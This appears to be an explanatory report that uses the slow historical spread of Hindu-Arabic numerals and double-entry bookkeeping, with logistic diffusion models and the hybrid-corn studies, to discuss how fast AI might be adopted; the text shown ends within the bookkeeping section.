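# What the slow spread of numerals, bookkeeping, printing and spreadsheets tells us about the speed of AI adoption

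## What is being compared, and how is the speed of adoption measured?

Diffusion is the spread of a tool among the people or organisations that could use it. It can be very slow even when the new tool is plainly better than the old one. Fibonacci explained calculation with the digits 0 to 9 to European readers in 1202, but those digits took about three centuries to largely replace Roman numerals in ordinary European accounts. The electronic spreadsheet, which also makes arithmetic easier, went from a single program for a home computer to standard office software in less than a decade.

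Forecasters disagree about what this history implies for artificial intelligence. Some expect people to adopt AI slowly, as they did earlier tools, however capable it becomes. Others reply that long delays are normal even for technologies that end up transforming the economy (electricity took decades to show up in productivity figures), and that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. Both views appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The disagreement matters for takeoff speed, meaning how quickly the world moves from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms output or research. Even a very capable system changes the economy gradually if its use spreads slowly or stays shallow, but it could transform the economy in a few years if people adopt it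 without the old delays.

This report compares numerals, bookkeeping, printing and spreadsheets. All four are general cognitive technologies, meaning tools for recording, calculating, copying or reasoning that are useful in many kinds of work. Hindu-Arabic numerals express any number using ten digits whose values depend on their position. Indian mathematicians had developed the system by about the seventh century, and it reached Latin Europe before the year 1000. In double-entry bookkeeping, a merchant enters every transaction twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. Some Italian firms used this method by about 1300, but many businesses still did not use it five hundred years later. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. More than two hundred European towns had presses by 1500, but Istanbul had no press printing books in Turkish until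 the 1720s. The spreadsheet, a grid of cells on a screen that recalculates whenever the user changes a number, dates from a program called VisiCalc, released in 1979.

### Arrival, spread and depth

The speed of adoption can mean several things. Arrival lag, which economists usually call the adoption lag, is the number of years between a tool's invention and its first real use in a given place. Spread time is the number of years use takes to grow from 10% to 90% of eventual adopters. Depth of use, which economists call the intensive margin, is how much of their work adopters do with the tool.

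A tool can be fast by one measure and slow by another. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, estimated arrival lags and intensity of use for 31 technologies since the late eighteenth century. The internet took on average 6 years to arrive in a country. Mechanical cotton spindles, which they date to 1779, took 117. On intensity the order flips. Converted in the way Fink and colleagues convert their overall average, the estimates put developing economies' use of the internet at about 44 percent of the level in rich countries, and their use of spindles at about 86 percent. The internet came quickly and stayed comparatively thin; spindles came very late, and the countries that got them used them heavily. (The intensity figure is not a clean measure of depth, since it combines the number of users with how much each one uses.)

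The same gap exists within a single country. If half of all firms have adopted a technology but most of them hardly use it, the 50 percent figure is a poor guide to its economic effect. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a 2026 report chapter from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, makes this point about diffusion statistics in general. According to the same chapter, people in virtually every country had tried ChatGPT within days of its release in November 2022. The arrival lag was therefore almost zero, but that doesn't tell us the spread time or the depth of use.

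### The logistic curve

Plot the share of adopters against time and the result is usually an S-curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again near saturation. The standard formula for it is the logistic:

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0)))

Here t is the date, and the share is the fraction of potential users who have adopted by then. K is the ceiling, the fraction who will ever adopt. The midpoint t0 is the date when the share reaches half of K and grows fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

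Spread time depends only on r. The share equals a tenth of K when e^(−r(t − t0)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 / r years before the midpoint, and nine tenths of K when it equals 1/9, ln 9 / r years after the midpoint. The climb from a tenth to nine tenths therefore takes 2 × ln 9 / r, or about 4.39 / r years. That is about 44 years when r = 0.1, 11 when r = 0.4, and 3 when r = 1.5. In the early years, r is also roughly the continuously compounded growth rate of the number of users, which grows by about a tenth each year at 0.1 and by about half at 0.4, and more than quadruples each year at 1.5.

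The spread time depends on neither K nor t0, so a tool can arrive very late or reach only a third of its possible users and still have a short spread time. Early on, the curve is almost a pure exponential and quite different values of K fit the same first few points, so anyone who fits a logistic to a tool's early years is mostly guessing at the ceiling, K.

The formula also describes how many adopters a technology has, not how intensively they use it. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Diego Comin and co-authors, who found that once they took intensity of use into account, a technology's growth in a country did not typically follow a logistic path.

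### Hybrid corn

In the founding study of this kind, *Hybrid Corn*, Zvi Griliches (1957) set out to explain the percentage of American corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, state by state and year by year. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and the "double cross" that Donald Jones proposed in 1918 made the seed practical to produce. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the data for each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He found each curve's ceiling by trying values until the data, plotted on special graph paper, fell on a straight line, and then estimated the other parameters by least squares.

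This reduced the data for each place to three numbers, which he called origin, slope and ceiling. The origin was the date at which hybrids covered a tenth of their eventual acreage. Iowa reached it around 1936, with a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100 percent. Alabama reached it around 1948, with a slope of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80 percent. His slope is the r of the formula above, so the spread time was about 4.3 years in Iowa, 8.6 in Alabama and 13 in Tennessee, the slowest state. The arrival lag, counted from Jones's proposal, was about 18 years in Iowa and 30 in Alabama.

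Griliches explained these differences mainly by profit. A hybrid that thrived in Iowa was often useless in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new varieties for each region, and Griliches called hybrid corn "a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to places with dense corn acreage, where each salesman could sell most. Southern farmers could not adopt seed that nobody had yet bred for them, so Griliches separated the date of availability from the speed of acceptance. Acceptance was faster where farmers gained more. Hybrids yielded some 15 to 20 percent more nearly everywhere, which added many more bushels on good land than on poor land. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) adds that farmers notice a large difference sooner than a small one. Even in Iowa, almost no farmer planted his whole crop with hybrids the first time he tried them, so depth of use lagged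 behind the count of adopters there too.

Paul David, an economic historian who worked on the same questions, raised two objections that matter for any comparison across tools. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, pointed out that the states are arbitrary units. The combined national curve is far more drawn out than the curve for any early state because the states started at different times. Comparing numerals in "Europe" with spreadsheets in "American offices" therefore gives numerals a longer spread time through the choice of unit alone. David also doubted that the gain was as uniform as Griliches made it. Hybrids brought their full gain only with fertiliser, more water, better weed control and the credit to buy new seed after a bad harvest. Some farms could manage these complementary changes, meaning the changes in skills, organisation, equipment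 or law that a tool needs before it brings its gains, more easily than others.

Richard Sutch's objection concerns the start of the adoption curve. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (Sutch 2008) returned to field trials that Griliches had set aside as unrepresentative of ordinary farms. Hybrids outyielded the old varieties in nearly all of the 166 district results from 1926 to 1940. But Sutch argued that in 1936 the extra yield was not yet a clear economic advantage, and Griliches's figure of 15 to 20 percent came from sources of 1940 and later. He credited the first wave of adoption to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture under Henry Wallace, who had founded the leading hybrid seed company and still had money in it. He credited the next wave to the droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one hybrid survived conspicuously well. If Sutch is right, the earliest adopters were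 responding more to persuasion than to proven profit. The comparison between states still holds up fairly well, since most of the acreage changed over after 1936, when breeders were improving the seed every year.

### Why the curve is S-shaped

Griliches used the logistic as a convenient summary and did not derive it from any account of how farmers decide. He later described time in his curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share rises over the years for reasons outside the formula. Economists have since offered several explanations for the rise.

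Epidemic models assume that people don't adopt a tool because they lack information about it, and that this information spreads by contact, as an infection does. Edwin Mansfield proposed this in 1961 for industrial machinery. If people mix at random, the chance that a given meeting is between a user and a non-user is proportional to share × (1 − share). If a constant fraction of those meetings produces a new user, the share grows at the rate r × share × (1 − share), which gives the logistic curve with K = 1. Growth is slow at the start because there are few users to learn from, and it slows again at the end because few non-users are left.

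Rank models, also called probit or threshold models, can explain slow adoption even when everyone is fully informed and acts sensibly. Potential adopters differ in how much they would gain from a tool, and at any moment only those above some threshold find it worth its cost. David built his version on the mechanical reaper, which American grain farmers took up in the decades before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same whether it cut ten acres or a hundred, so it paid only on farms above a break-even size. As the machine improved and became cheaper relative to harvest labour, that size fell and smaller farms adopted it too. Most farms are of middling size, so adoption speeds up when the threshold reaches that range. With a suitable distribution of farm sizes and a threshold that falls by a constant percentage each year, adoption follows an exact logistic curve, and r is that percentage multiplied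 by a number for how tightly the sizes cluster. If the threshold falls 5 percent a year and the clustering number is 2, r is 0.1 and the spread takes 44 years.

In an epidemic model, late adopters are missing out and better information would speed adoption, whereas in David's model they are right to wait, and only a cheaper or better tool will lead them to adopt. David also concluded that r alone is not evidence of how profitable an innovation is, which undercuts Griliches and Mansfield's interpretation of it. Merchants who kept using Roman numerals may have been slow to learn, or they may have had little to gain from changing.

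A tool's payoff may also depend on who else has it. In *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, Karshenas and Stoneman distinguished two ways other adopters make a machine less attractive. Under a stock effect, each firm that adopts a cost-cutting machine lowers the product's price, so the machine is worth less to the next firm. Under an order effect, early adopters take the best sites or the scarce skilled workers. Using data on computer-controlled machine tools in British engineering, they found strong support for rank effects and for epidemic effects, in which firms learn from other users, but little for stock or order effects.

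The opposite case is a network effect, where a tool becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. In the model in Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, the cost of joining falls steadily, but for a while two outcomes are stable: few people join because few others have, or many join because many have. When the cost falls a little further, the low outcome disappears and use jumps to the high one. Because people take time to react, the jump appears in the data as the steep part of an ordinary-looking S-curve.

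So the shape of the curve cannot settle which account is correct. Luís Cabral suggested also looking at depth, meaning average use per adopter. When adopters differ and there is no network effect, heavy users come first and the average falls as lighter users join. When the tool spreads by chance contact, the average stays flat. With strong network effects it rises, at least at first. The number of American fax machines shot up around 1987, while pages per machine rose and then fell, which seemed to fit the pattern for strong network effects. But as prices dropped, fewer people in each office shared a machine, so use per person may have kept rising. That would fit spread by chance contact combined with network effects equally well.

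We have no measure like pages per machine for medieval numerals. Nobody counted the people who used them, so historians reconstruct the spread from surviving account books, treatises and inscriptions.

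## Why did Hindu-Arabic numerals take three centuries to spread across Europe?

Medieval merchants did sums by moving counters on a ruled board and wrote the answers in Roman numerals, which was good enough for most business. The digits 0 to 9 were a large improvement mainly for people who spent their days multiplying and dividing awkward fractions, who in the thirteenth century were Italian merchants dealing in foreign money. Others had less reason to switch, and those who wanted to had to find a teacher. Historians still disagree about how much this explains, because clerks who knew the new digits often kept writing Roman numerals for another century or so.

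### Counters against pens

Roman numerals are additive, so a reader of CCXVII adds 100, 100, 10, 5, 1 and 1 to get 217. Hindu-Arabic numerals are positional. The 2 in 217 stands for two hundred because it is in the third column from the right, and a zero distinguishes 207 from 27. The columns also let people calculate in writing, working on one column at a time and carrying to the next.

There is no evidence that anyone in the Middle Ages calculated directly with written Roman numerals, and nobody needed to, because clerks could use a counting board. Durham (1992) describes the board in *The Introduction of "Arabic" Numerals in European Accounting*. Its lines stood for I, X, C and M, and the spaces between them for V, L and D. Clerks showed 217 with two counters on the C line, one on the X line, one in the V space and two on the I line. To add another number, they laid down its counters too,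 and whenever a line or space filled up, they cleared it and put one counter in the next place up. They could then read the total directly as a Roman numeral.

The counting board supplied the place value that written Roman numerals lacked. It also made English money easy to add, because a clerk had only to remember that twelve pence carried to one shilling and twenty shillings to one pound. Any table and a handful of tokens would do, whereas calculating with a pen used up expensive paper or parchment.

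Calculating with a pen had other advantages. The economic historian Raffaele Danna points out in *Figuring Out* (2021) that it needed no separate device and left the working on the page, so someone could check a calculation without redoing it all. It also came with a general way of writing fractions, which was probably the main attraction for the first merchants to use the digits.

### Silver from Avignon to Genoa

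Danna translates a problem from a manual of about 1339 by Paolo dell'Abaco, who taught arithmetic in Florence. A merchant buys silver in Avignon, where a mark weighs 8 ounces and costs 75 soldi. In Genoa the same piece of silver weighs 8¼ local ounces. At what price per mark must the merchant sell it there to break even?

A Genoese mark is also 8 ounces, so the merchant now has slightly more than one mark to sell and can charge slightly less for each. Paolo's rule is to multiply the price by the weight in the first city and divide by the weight in the second:

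75 × 8 = 600

600 ÷ 8¼ = 72 soldi 8 8/11 denari

Someone working with a pen writes 8¼ as 33/4 and divides 2,400 by 33, which gives 72 soldi with 24/33, or 8/11, of a soldo left over. A soldo is 12 denari, so the fraction is 96/11, or 8 8/11, denari. This method, the "rule of three", finds the fourth term of a proportion from the other three. Teachers applied it to exchange, interest, partners' shares and the mixing of metals.

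Roman fractions could not express this answer, because no combination of twelfths and their subdivisions makes exactly 8/11. A clerk with counters could still come close, since the final 8/11 of a denaro is less than a thousandth of the price. The main gain from calculating with a pen therefore can't have been exactness on a single sale, and was more likely having one routine that worked for any pair of weights or currencies.

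Small differences did matter when merchants moved large sums. In a Pisan manual from the early fourteenth century, someone in Florence must pay 500 pounds in Bologna and can send any of three coins. One coin is worth 20 denari in Florence and 12 in Bologna, another 48 and 30, and the third 40 and 25. Each denaro paid in Bologna costs 1⅔ Florentine denari with the first coin and 1.6 with either of the others. The full payment therefore costs 833 pounds 6 soldi 8 denari with the first coin and 800 pounds with the others, a saving of 4 percent.

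Italians faced such sums constantly. They kept accounts in units that often matched no coin, and the values of gold, silver and base-metal coins kept shifting, so a bookkeeper had to convert almost every cash payment. Merchant-bankers also developed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another city and currency. Because the Church banned interest, they used pairs of exchanges to lend at a profit, and the profit depended on how the rates moved in two cities.

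### Danna's 1,280 textbooks

Danna traced the spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals by counting the books that taught them. His database holds 1,280 practical arithmetic texts, 342 in manuscript and 938 in print, dating from Fibonacci's book of 1202 to 1600. They come from more than 340 authors and over 130 cities. He started from existing catalogues, above all Warren Van Egmond's list of Italian manuals and David Eugene Smith's survey of early printed arithmetics, and added library databases and his own visits to archives in Italy, England and France. He left out books without the numerals, reprints of ancient works and most university treatises. Each manuscript copy or printed edition counts as one text. He recorded the contents of 1,051 of the texts, using other scholars' studies for some.

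Four of the texts date from the thirteenth century, 41 from the fourteenth, 225 from the fifteenth and 1,009 from the sixteenth. The earliest manuals after Fibonacci come from central Italy around 1290, and nearly all those written up to 1350 come from Tuscany, Venice and the colonies of Italian merchants at Avignon and Montpellier. Spanish manuals appear around 1400. Around 1450 a monk in Regensburg, a German city on the trade routes to Italy, wrote the first known practical arithmetic north of the Alps to use the digits.

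Between 1475 and 1525, writers and printers produced manuals in Lyon, Paris, Cologne, Augsburg, Leipzig and Vienna. A Brussels edition followed in the Low Countries in 1508, and in 1536 or 1537 a printer in St Albans issued the oldest English manual to survive complete. More than 25 editions had appeared in London by 1575, and more than 50 by 1600. Italian output had levelled off after 1478 at about twelve texts every five years. Danna interprets this as saturation, but acknowledges that sixteenth-century wars may have held output down.

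The arithmetic manuals spread overland from one city to others nearby, rather than along the sea trade routes. England came last, even though Italian merchants were prominent in English finance by 1277 and their galleys were a mainstay of English overseas trade in the fifteenth century. German merchants' sons, including the future banker Jakob Fugger, learned commerce in Venice and took their training home. Arithmetic spread with people who could teach it, and shipping goods from Genoa to Southampton didn't require anyone at the port to learn it.

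The cities of the Hanseatic League, the association of trading towns around the Baltic and North Sea, were also late, though they were rich and commercial. By 1525 only Cologne and Erfurt, both on the League's edge, had published a manual. Gdansk followed in 1538, Lübeck in 1547, Hamburg in 1549 and Amsterdam in 1563. Danna checked whether religion could explain the pattern and found no neat match. He suggests that Hanseatic merchants traded less with the south, that they resisted foreign methods, or that southern merchants guarded theirs. His evidence for the last two is thin, mostly German authors' habit of calling the digits "welsch", roughly "from the Latin south".

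Textbooks are an imperfect guide to when people began using the digits. Italian bankers had worked in northern Europe with the digits for at least two centuries before local manuals appeared there, so the manuals show when northerners could learn the digits locally, which was well after their first use in the region. Few early manuscripts survive from Spain and southern France, which may make Italy's lead look longer than it was. Counting books by place of publication also misses imports, since a Lübeck merchant could have owned a book from Leipzig. Still, account books changed at about the same time as the manuals arrived. Digits began to appear in Augsburg accounts in the late fifteenth century and in Antwerp accounts from about 1550. In *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals* (2026), the book-length version of the study, Danna estimates that the digits took nearly three centuries to become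 established in northern Europe.

### Exchange dealers, schools and everyone else

*The spread of Hindu-Arabic numerals among practitioners in Italy and England* (Danna, 2023) compares the earliest and latest cases and finds the same sequence two centuries apart. Merchants who dealt in foreign exchange first learned the digits informally. Then enough other people wanted lessons that teachers could make a living, and the schools spread the digits to other trades.

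Arithmetic schools opened in Italy from the late thirteenth century. Italians called them abacus schools, but *abaco* meant reckoning of any kind. Children usually attended from about age 11 to 13, and lay masters taught them in Italian to calculate both with counters and with the pen. Historians have traced more than 70 masters in over 20 schools in Florence alone. Pistoia founded its school arguing that merchants and artisans could not do their work properly without arithmetic. In Florence and Venice, pupils' fees paid for the schools. By the fifteenth century carpenters, physicians and painters owned arithmetic manuals, and the painter Piero della Francesca wrote one.

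Schools also made a general switch possible by teaching a whole generation of boys the same methods. No single merchant could have brought about that switch alone, because a bill of exchange or a page of digits is useful only if the recipient can read and trust it. Danna therefore compares the new commercial methods to a network effect.

English scholars had known the digits since the twelfth century, as early as scholars almost anywhere in Latin Europe, but royal officials did not use them. Richard FitzNeal, the treasurer, wrote in the same century that the Exchequer did its accounts by its own custom, with counters on a large cloth, rather than by the rules of arithmetic. The sheriffs who came to settle their debts were mostly illiterate and could not have followed arithmetic done with a pen. The official moving the counters sat where everyone could watch his hand.

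In England too, merchants who dealt in exchange were the first to adopt the numerals. The Cely family, who exported wool, knew them in the 1470s and 1480s and seem to have been among the first English merchants to use bills of exchange. The Kytsons, who traded with the Low Countries, were calculating with them in the early sixteenth century. Hostility to Italians may have slowed adoption. English merchants resented the Italians' dominance of exchange, and Londoners rioted against them in 1456.

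Teachers then arrived from the continent. Humfrey Baker, an English master, complained in 1574 that foreigners boasting of superior skill had "painted the corners and postes in every place within this Citie" with advertisements. English readers already had a good book of their own, *The Ground of Artes*, which the Welsh-born physician Robert Recorde published in 1543 for people who lacked a teacher. It had gone through more than forty printings by 1699. Recorde included a section on counters, which later editors dropped.

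Public accounts lagged behind private ones. Port officials at Southampton, where Italian ships called, used some digits as early as 1435, but most English public accounts adopted them only from the seventeenth century. Public bookkeepers in the Low Countries also adopted them some decades after merchants did. University men could be even further behind. Samuel Pepys, whose education had included no practical arithmetic, was already a senior navy official when he began learning his multiplication table from a ship's mate in 1662.

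### Two notations on one page

Even in Italy, Hindu-Arabic numerals did not immediately replace Roman numerals. Durham found the earliest published commercial examples in the Gallerani firm's journals from 1305, where most of the digits are dates or page references, and in a Pisan firm's trial balances from 1326. Trial balances were internal checks on the books, so clerks could write them however was convenient. The Medici bank used digits for side notes by 1406 but in its main entries only from 1439.

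Conti's *Chiffres arabes et logiques administratives* (2023) examines this overlap in sixty of Bologna's city finance registers from 1347 to 1434. In the first register with any digits, the notary wrote each page total in Roman numerals in the middle of the lower margin, and someone else, very probably the auditor, wrote running totals in digits in the corner. In 1365 the only new symbol is the zero. The notary kept separate columns for lire, soldi and denari and wrote a 0 in any column a payment left empty, so that nobody would read a figure in the wrong column. A works officer's notebook from 1389 has only digits. In the treasury register of 1431–34, the notary listed and added sums in digits, then entered Roman numerals in the official margin.

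Conti concludes that the choice of numerals depended largely on what the document was for. Officials used Hindu-Arabic numerals in working papers and Roman numerals in registers meant for the city's archive. They already knew the new system, so a lack of teachers can't explain why they kept using the old one.

| Accounts | Digits first found | Digits in general or main use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
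| Tuscan firms (Durham) | 1305 | 1439, Medici bank | about 135 years |
| Florentine tax records (Danna) | about 1350 | 1427 | about 75 years |
| Bologna city finances (Conti) | 1347 | after 1434 | more than 85 years |
| Antwerp, private and public (Danna) | about 1550 | 1580s | about 30 years |

These dates depend on which books survive, and the end dates are rough, but they suggest that the "three centuries" were mostly a series of local delays. As with the American states in Griliches's study of hybrid corn, adoption looks much slower when places that started at different dates are combined than it does in any one of them. Antwerp started late, when it already had printed manuals and schools, and changed over in about a generation.

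### Did Florence ban the digits in 1299?

Popular histories often attribute the delay to official hostility, usually citing a Florentine ban of 1299. Conti mentions the ban as fact. The rule did exist, in the statutes of the Arte del Cambio, the moneychangers' guild, which renewed it several times. In Durham's full translation, it forbids members to record payments or receipts in their books "in the manner or letter[s] of the abacus" and tells them to write openly and in full, by letters.

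The guild's article does not mention Arabic or Indian numerals. "Abacus" could then mean any kind of calculation, so Durham thinks the guild may have meant something else, such as drawing the positions of the counters as dots, which a cheat could easily alter. The neighbouring articles deal with usury and notaries, so fraud was probably the concern. The wording does not support the common explanation that digits were easier to forge than Roman numerals, and Durham doubts that they were. If the rule did target the digits, he thinks the guild was more likely keeping out a practice accepted in Pisa than responding to widespread use in Florence.

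Whatever the guild intended, its rule can't account for much of the delay. It applied to one trade in one city and only to what members wrote in their books, so they could still calculate as they liked. Florence later became the leading centre of abacus teaching, and its tax officials were using digits within about fifty years. Officials in Bologna, who were not subject to the rule, kept Roman numerals in their formal registers for at least as long.

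### Gain or habit?

Danna argues that merchants switched when the gain from using the digits exceeded the effort and expense of learning them. Exchange dealing raised the gain, while schools, and later printing, reduced the effort and expense. Like the rank models economists use to explain the adoption of farm machinery, this account treats many late adopters as sensible people with little to gain. It explains well who adopted the digits first. It also fits the late adoption in the Hanseatic towns if their merchants did less exchange business, but that remains to be shown.

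Stephen Chrisomalis, an anthropologist who studies number systems, thinks this kind of explanation gives the digits too much credit. In an interview with Grace East about his book *Reckonings* (2020), he argued that people have mostly used written numbers to record and label, and have calculated by other means. If so, ease of multiplication hardly mattered to a clerk choosing between XVII and 17 in a ledger. He adds that no one in western Europe is known to have complained in writing that Roman numerals were inefficient until the late seventeenth century, long after they had been replaced. He attributes their replacement to the growth of schooling, commerce and literacy between 1400 and 1600. In the book he also argues that writers adopted the numerals other writers used, out of fashion, prestige or a wish to be understood.

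An awkward notation can last if people seldom calculate with it. *Review of Numerical Notation*, a 2015 review of an earlier book by Chrisomalis, gives calendar dates as an example. Working out the number of days between two dates is tedious, but people rarely need to do it, and changing the calendar would cost a great deal.

The lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it looks, because people calculated with counters and anyone dissatisfied with the old method would have blamed those. John Palsgrave's French textbook of 1530 includes a sample sentence boasting of working out a sum six times with the pen before someone else can do it once with counters. Durham discounts the sentence as tendentious and notes that ten years later Palsgrave still wrote of counters as if they were the normal way to reach a total. Even so, the sentence compares the speed of the two methods and favours the pen.

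Durham sides with those who doubt that demand drove the switch to the new digits. He found no merchants complaining about the speed or quality of their arithmetic, and the English Exchequer had no trouble handling kings' debts to Italian bankers with counters. The digits entered account books in the late fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries, when much of the European economy was shrinking. This weakens any claim that expanding trade forced the change, but exchange dealers may still have gained from the digits whatever the state of trade.

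The copying account also has gaps. Andrew Dillon, reviewing *Reckonings*, praised the book but found the evidence sparse and some claims too confident, and noted that it largely passes over decades of research on how innovations spread. Copying alone favours whatever is already common. Roman numerals still outnumbered digits in English printed books around 1500, so a printer who followed the majority would have kept them. Something else must have created the first large group of digit users, and Danna's exchange dealers and their schools are the best available candidate.

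On present evidence, the numerals' usefulness in calculation explains why they began to spread and the route they took across Europe. It explains much less about the final step, when clerks who had long calculated with digits began to use them in formal records. At that stage the document's reader mattered more than the writer's convenience, as Chrisomalis argues and the Bologna registers support.

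Better evidence could test how much of the spread came from the gain in calculation and how much from merchants following each other. If the gain in calculation explained all of it, exchange dealers in any one town should have changed their ledgers first, then wholesalers, then shopkeepers, whatever their neighbours were doing. If merchants mainly followed each other, different trades in the same town should have changed together, and a merchant who learned the digits in Venice might have gone back to Roman numerals after returning to a town that still used them.

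The surviving ledgers are too uneven to show this, because thousands exist from Florence but no complete banker's account book exists from Venice before 1500. Danna suggests looking at the accounts of building projects, which have survived unusually well. They would make a good test, because a building clerk mostly added up wages and materials and had little use for the rule of three. If building sites adopted the numerals as early as banks in the same town, then calculation mattered less to their spread than Danna supposes.

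## Why did most merchants do without double-entry bookkeeping for so long?

The idea that late adopters had little to gain is easier to test for bookkeeping than for numerals, because many merchants outside Italy learned double entry and then didn't use it. Some Italian firms kept complete double-entry books by about 1300, but several leading London merchants still didn't around 1650. The method took a lot of clerical work, which was worthwhile for banks, partnerships and firms with distant branches, but a merchant who ran his own business from one counting-house could learn most of what he needed from simpler books.

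### Wool for 100, sold for 130

Suppose a merchant puts 100 florins into a new business, spends it all on wool and sells the wool on credit to a customer called Piero for 130. His ledger has a separate account for each person and each kind of property, with a debit side on the left and a credit side on the right. He debits the account that receives something and credits the account that gives it, so he writes every amount twice:

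| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant puts in 100 | Cash 100 | Capital 100 |
| He buys wool for 100 | Wool 100 | Cash 100 |
| He sells the wool to Piero for 130 | Piero 130 | Wool 130 |

To check the books he makes a trial balance, adding up all the debits and all the credits. Here both come to 330. If he had written 13 instead of 130 in Piero's account, the debits would have come to 213 and he would have known to look for a mistake. The check can't reveal a sale he forgot to record at all, or a wrong amount he entered on both sides.

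The wool account now has 100 on the debit side and 130 on the credit side, and no wool is left, so the difference of 30 is profit. The merchant moves it to a profit-and-loss account and from there to capital, which rises from 100 to 130. That equals the 130 Piero owes him, which is now the business's only asset. If he had sold only half the wool, he would first have to value the rest. Double entry doesn't help with that, as Toms (2016) points out in *Double entry and the rise of capitalism*, because the books balance whether the valuation is right or wrong.

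A single-entry bookkeeper would record only that Piero owed 130. Such notes reminded merchants of debts and could serve as evidence in court, and Basu and Waymire (2023) point out in *The Evolution of Double-Entry Bookkeeping* that large organisations thrived on single entry for thousands of years. A merchant using single entry could also work out his profit. He counted his cash, his goods and the debts owed to him, subtracted what he owed and compared the result with the last count, which here gives 130 − 100 = 30 again. He did without double entry's arithmetical check and its running record of what each line of goods had earned.

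### Bankers at the Bologna fair

Historians date the start of double entry differently because they define it differently. Those who looked for a complete system, with profit accounts and balance sheets, once took Genoa's city accounts from 1340 as the earliest example. With looser criteria, they moved the date back to the ledgers of two Florentine firms in what is now France, from 1296 and 1299. In *The emergence of double entry bookkeeping* (2024), the accounting historian Alan Sangster goes back further by looking for individual transactions that a bookkeeper entered as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another, with enough detail to identify the matching account.

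Sangster finds such entries in a ledger that Florentine bankers kept at a fair in Bologna in 1211. Four pages survive, with 44 accounts and more than 160 entries. One credit entry ends with a note that the clerk had "posted to debit above", and the matching debit is in the account just above. The bankers may not have entered everything this way, and they probably recorded interest in a separate book. Sangster sees the ledger as an early stage of the method that Florentine firms were using for all their transactions by the 1290s.

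He explains its origin by the shortage of good coins. A payment of 8 pounds took more than 1,920 silver pennies, and someone had to check each one. Bankers avoided this by moving the sum between customers' accounts, which takes two entries, a debit to the payer and a credit to the payee. At regional fairs they also dealt with strangers who might dispute a debt, so they wrote down witnesses, guarantors and terms that a court could examine. His explanation fits the entries, but it rests on four pages and on what historians know of the fairs, since the bankers left no explanation of their own.

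### How many merchants used it?

Account books have survived too unevenly to show what share of firms used double entry. The historian Richard Goldthwaite, quoted in Tognetti's *Una civiltà di ragionieri* (2020), counted about 2,500 private account books from Florence up to 1500 and nearly 10,000 by 1600. Many are not in double entry. Florentine families kept old ledgers for centuries, partly as proof of a distinguished past, while families in Venice, Genoa and Milan usually threw theirs away. As a result, those three cities together have fewer private account books from the late Middle Ages than the much smaller town of Arezzo.

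According to *Pacioli's Forgotten Book* (Sangster, Stoner and colleagues, 2012), the firm of Francesco Datini, a merchant from Prato near Florence, moved from single to double entry in the 1380s. Datini wrote that many of his fellow townsmen kept no account books at all. Richard Marshall examined the surviving books of Prato's local merchants and tradesmen and found none in double entry. Even within a few miles of Florence, the method seems to have been for large firms with business elsewhere.

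The economist Basil Yamey, who reports Marshall's result in *Pacioli's De Scripturis in the Context of the Spread of Double Entry* (2004), knew of just one surviving English example of double entry from the sixteenth century. This was the journal that Thomas Gresham, a merchant who spent years in Antwerp, began in 1546. For the seventeenth century, Yamey could name eight merchants who used the method, along with the East India Company and the Bank of England. Other prominent merchants, including Sir Thomas Cullum and Sir William Turner, did not use it. One historian thought merchants in Antwerp, the busiest market in sixteenth-century Europe, used double entry extensively, while two others thought they used it little.

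Spain seems to have been quicker. Denzel, in *Bookkeeping as a 'key technology' of pre-modern commerce*, dates the first evidence in Castile to 1465 and general use there to the 1520s. But historians may be counting different things. Yamey warns that some have probably treated any ledger with debits and credits on facing pages as double entry.

Even merchants who adopted double-entry bookkeeping often used little of it. In 1959 Yamey examined seven sets of double-entry books kept between 1655 and 1774 (summarised in Ryan, 2014, *Did double-entry bookkeeping contribute to economic development, specifically the introduction of capitalism?*). Four left out some assets and debts. Three of the owners balanced their books every year, three did so irregularly, and one never did in eleven years. Three sets did not balance when Yamey checked them. He had not chosen the books to be representative,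 but they show that a count of adopters would overstate how fully merchants used the method.

According to The New Republic's *Accounted For*, accounting became central to English merchant life in the eighteenth century. Some businesses kept single-entry books well into the industrial era. Double-entry bookkeeping therefore took about 250 years to get from the Florentine ledgers of the 1290s to English merchants' own books, and at least two centuries more to spread among English firms.

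### Slow, or right to wait?

A merchant was right to wait if double entry would have cost him more than it saved, and only otherwise was he slow to adopt it. Suppose the extra entries and the balancing took 20 florins' worth of a clerk's time each year, and the method saved a fiftieth of a florin on each credit transaction by catching errors and helping to win disputes. A merchant would then need more than 1,000 such transactions a year to gain from it, and one with 300 would lose 14 florins a year. As with the mechanical reaper, more merchants would cross the threshold over time, in this case because trade grew or clerks became easier to find.

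*The Birth of Modern Accounting and Finance*, a 2025 essay from Chicago Booth, uses a threshold of this kind to explain why the method appeared when it did. Italian merchants and bankers needed enough transactions to support the cost of elaborate records. Such records could take a lot of work. Some of the profit calculations of the Fuggers, a family of merchant-bankers in Augsburg, run to more than a hundred pages.

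The main rival explanation is that merchants had trouble learning the method. The mathematician Luca Pacioli published the first printed account in Venice in 1494, and historians once credited him with spreading double entry across Europe. Yamey doubts that many merchants even knew of the book. The bookkeeping was a small part of the *Summa*, a mathematical encyclopaedia of more than 600 large pages. Pacioli included no worked set of accounts and muddled the instructions for closing the ledger. Domenico Manzoni's manual of 1540 was far more practical, with 300 sample transactions entered in model books. *In defense of Pacioli* (Sangster, Stoner and colleagues, 2011) rejects Yamey's criticisms and maintains that Pacioli wrote mainly for merchants and their sons.

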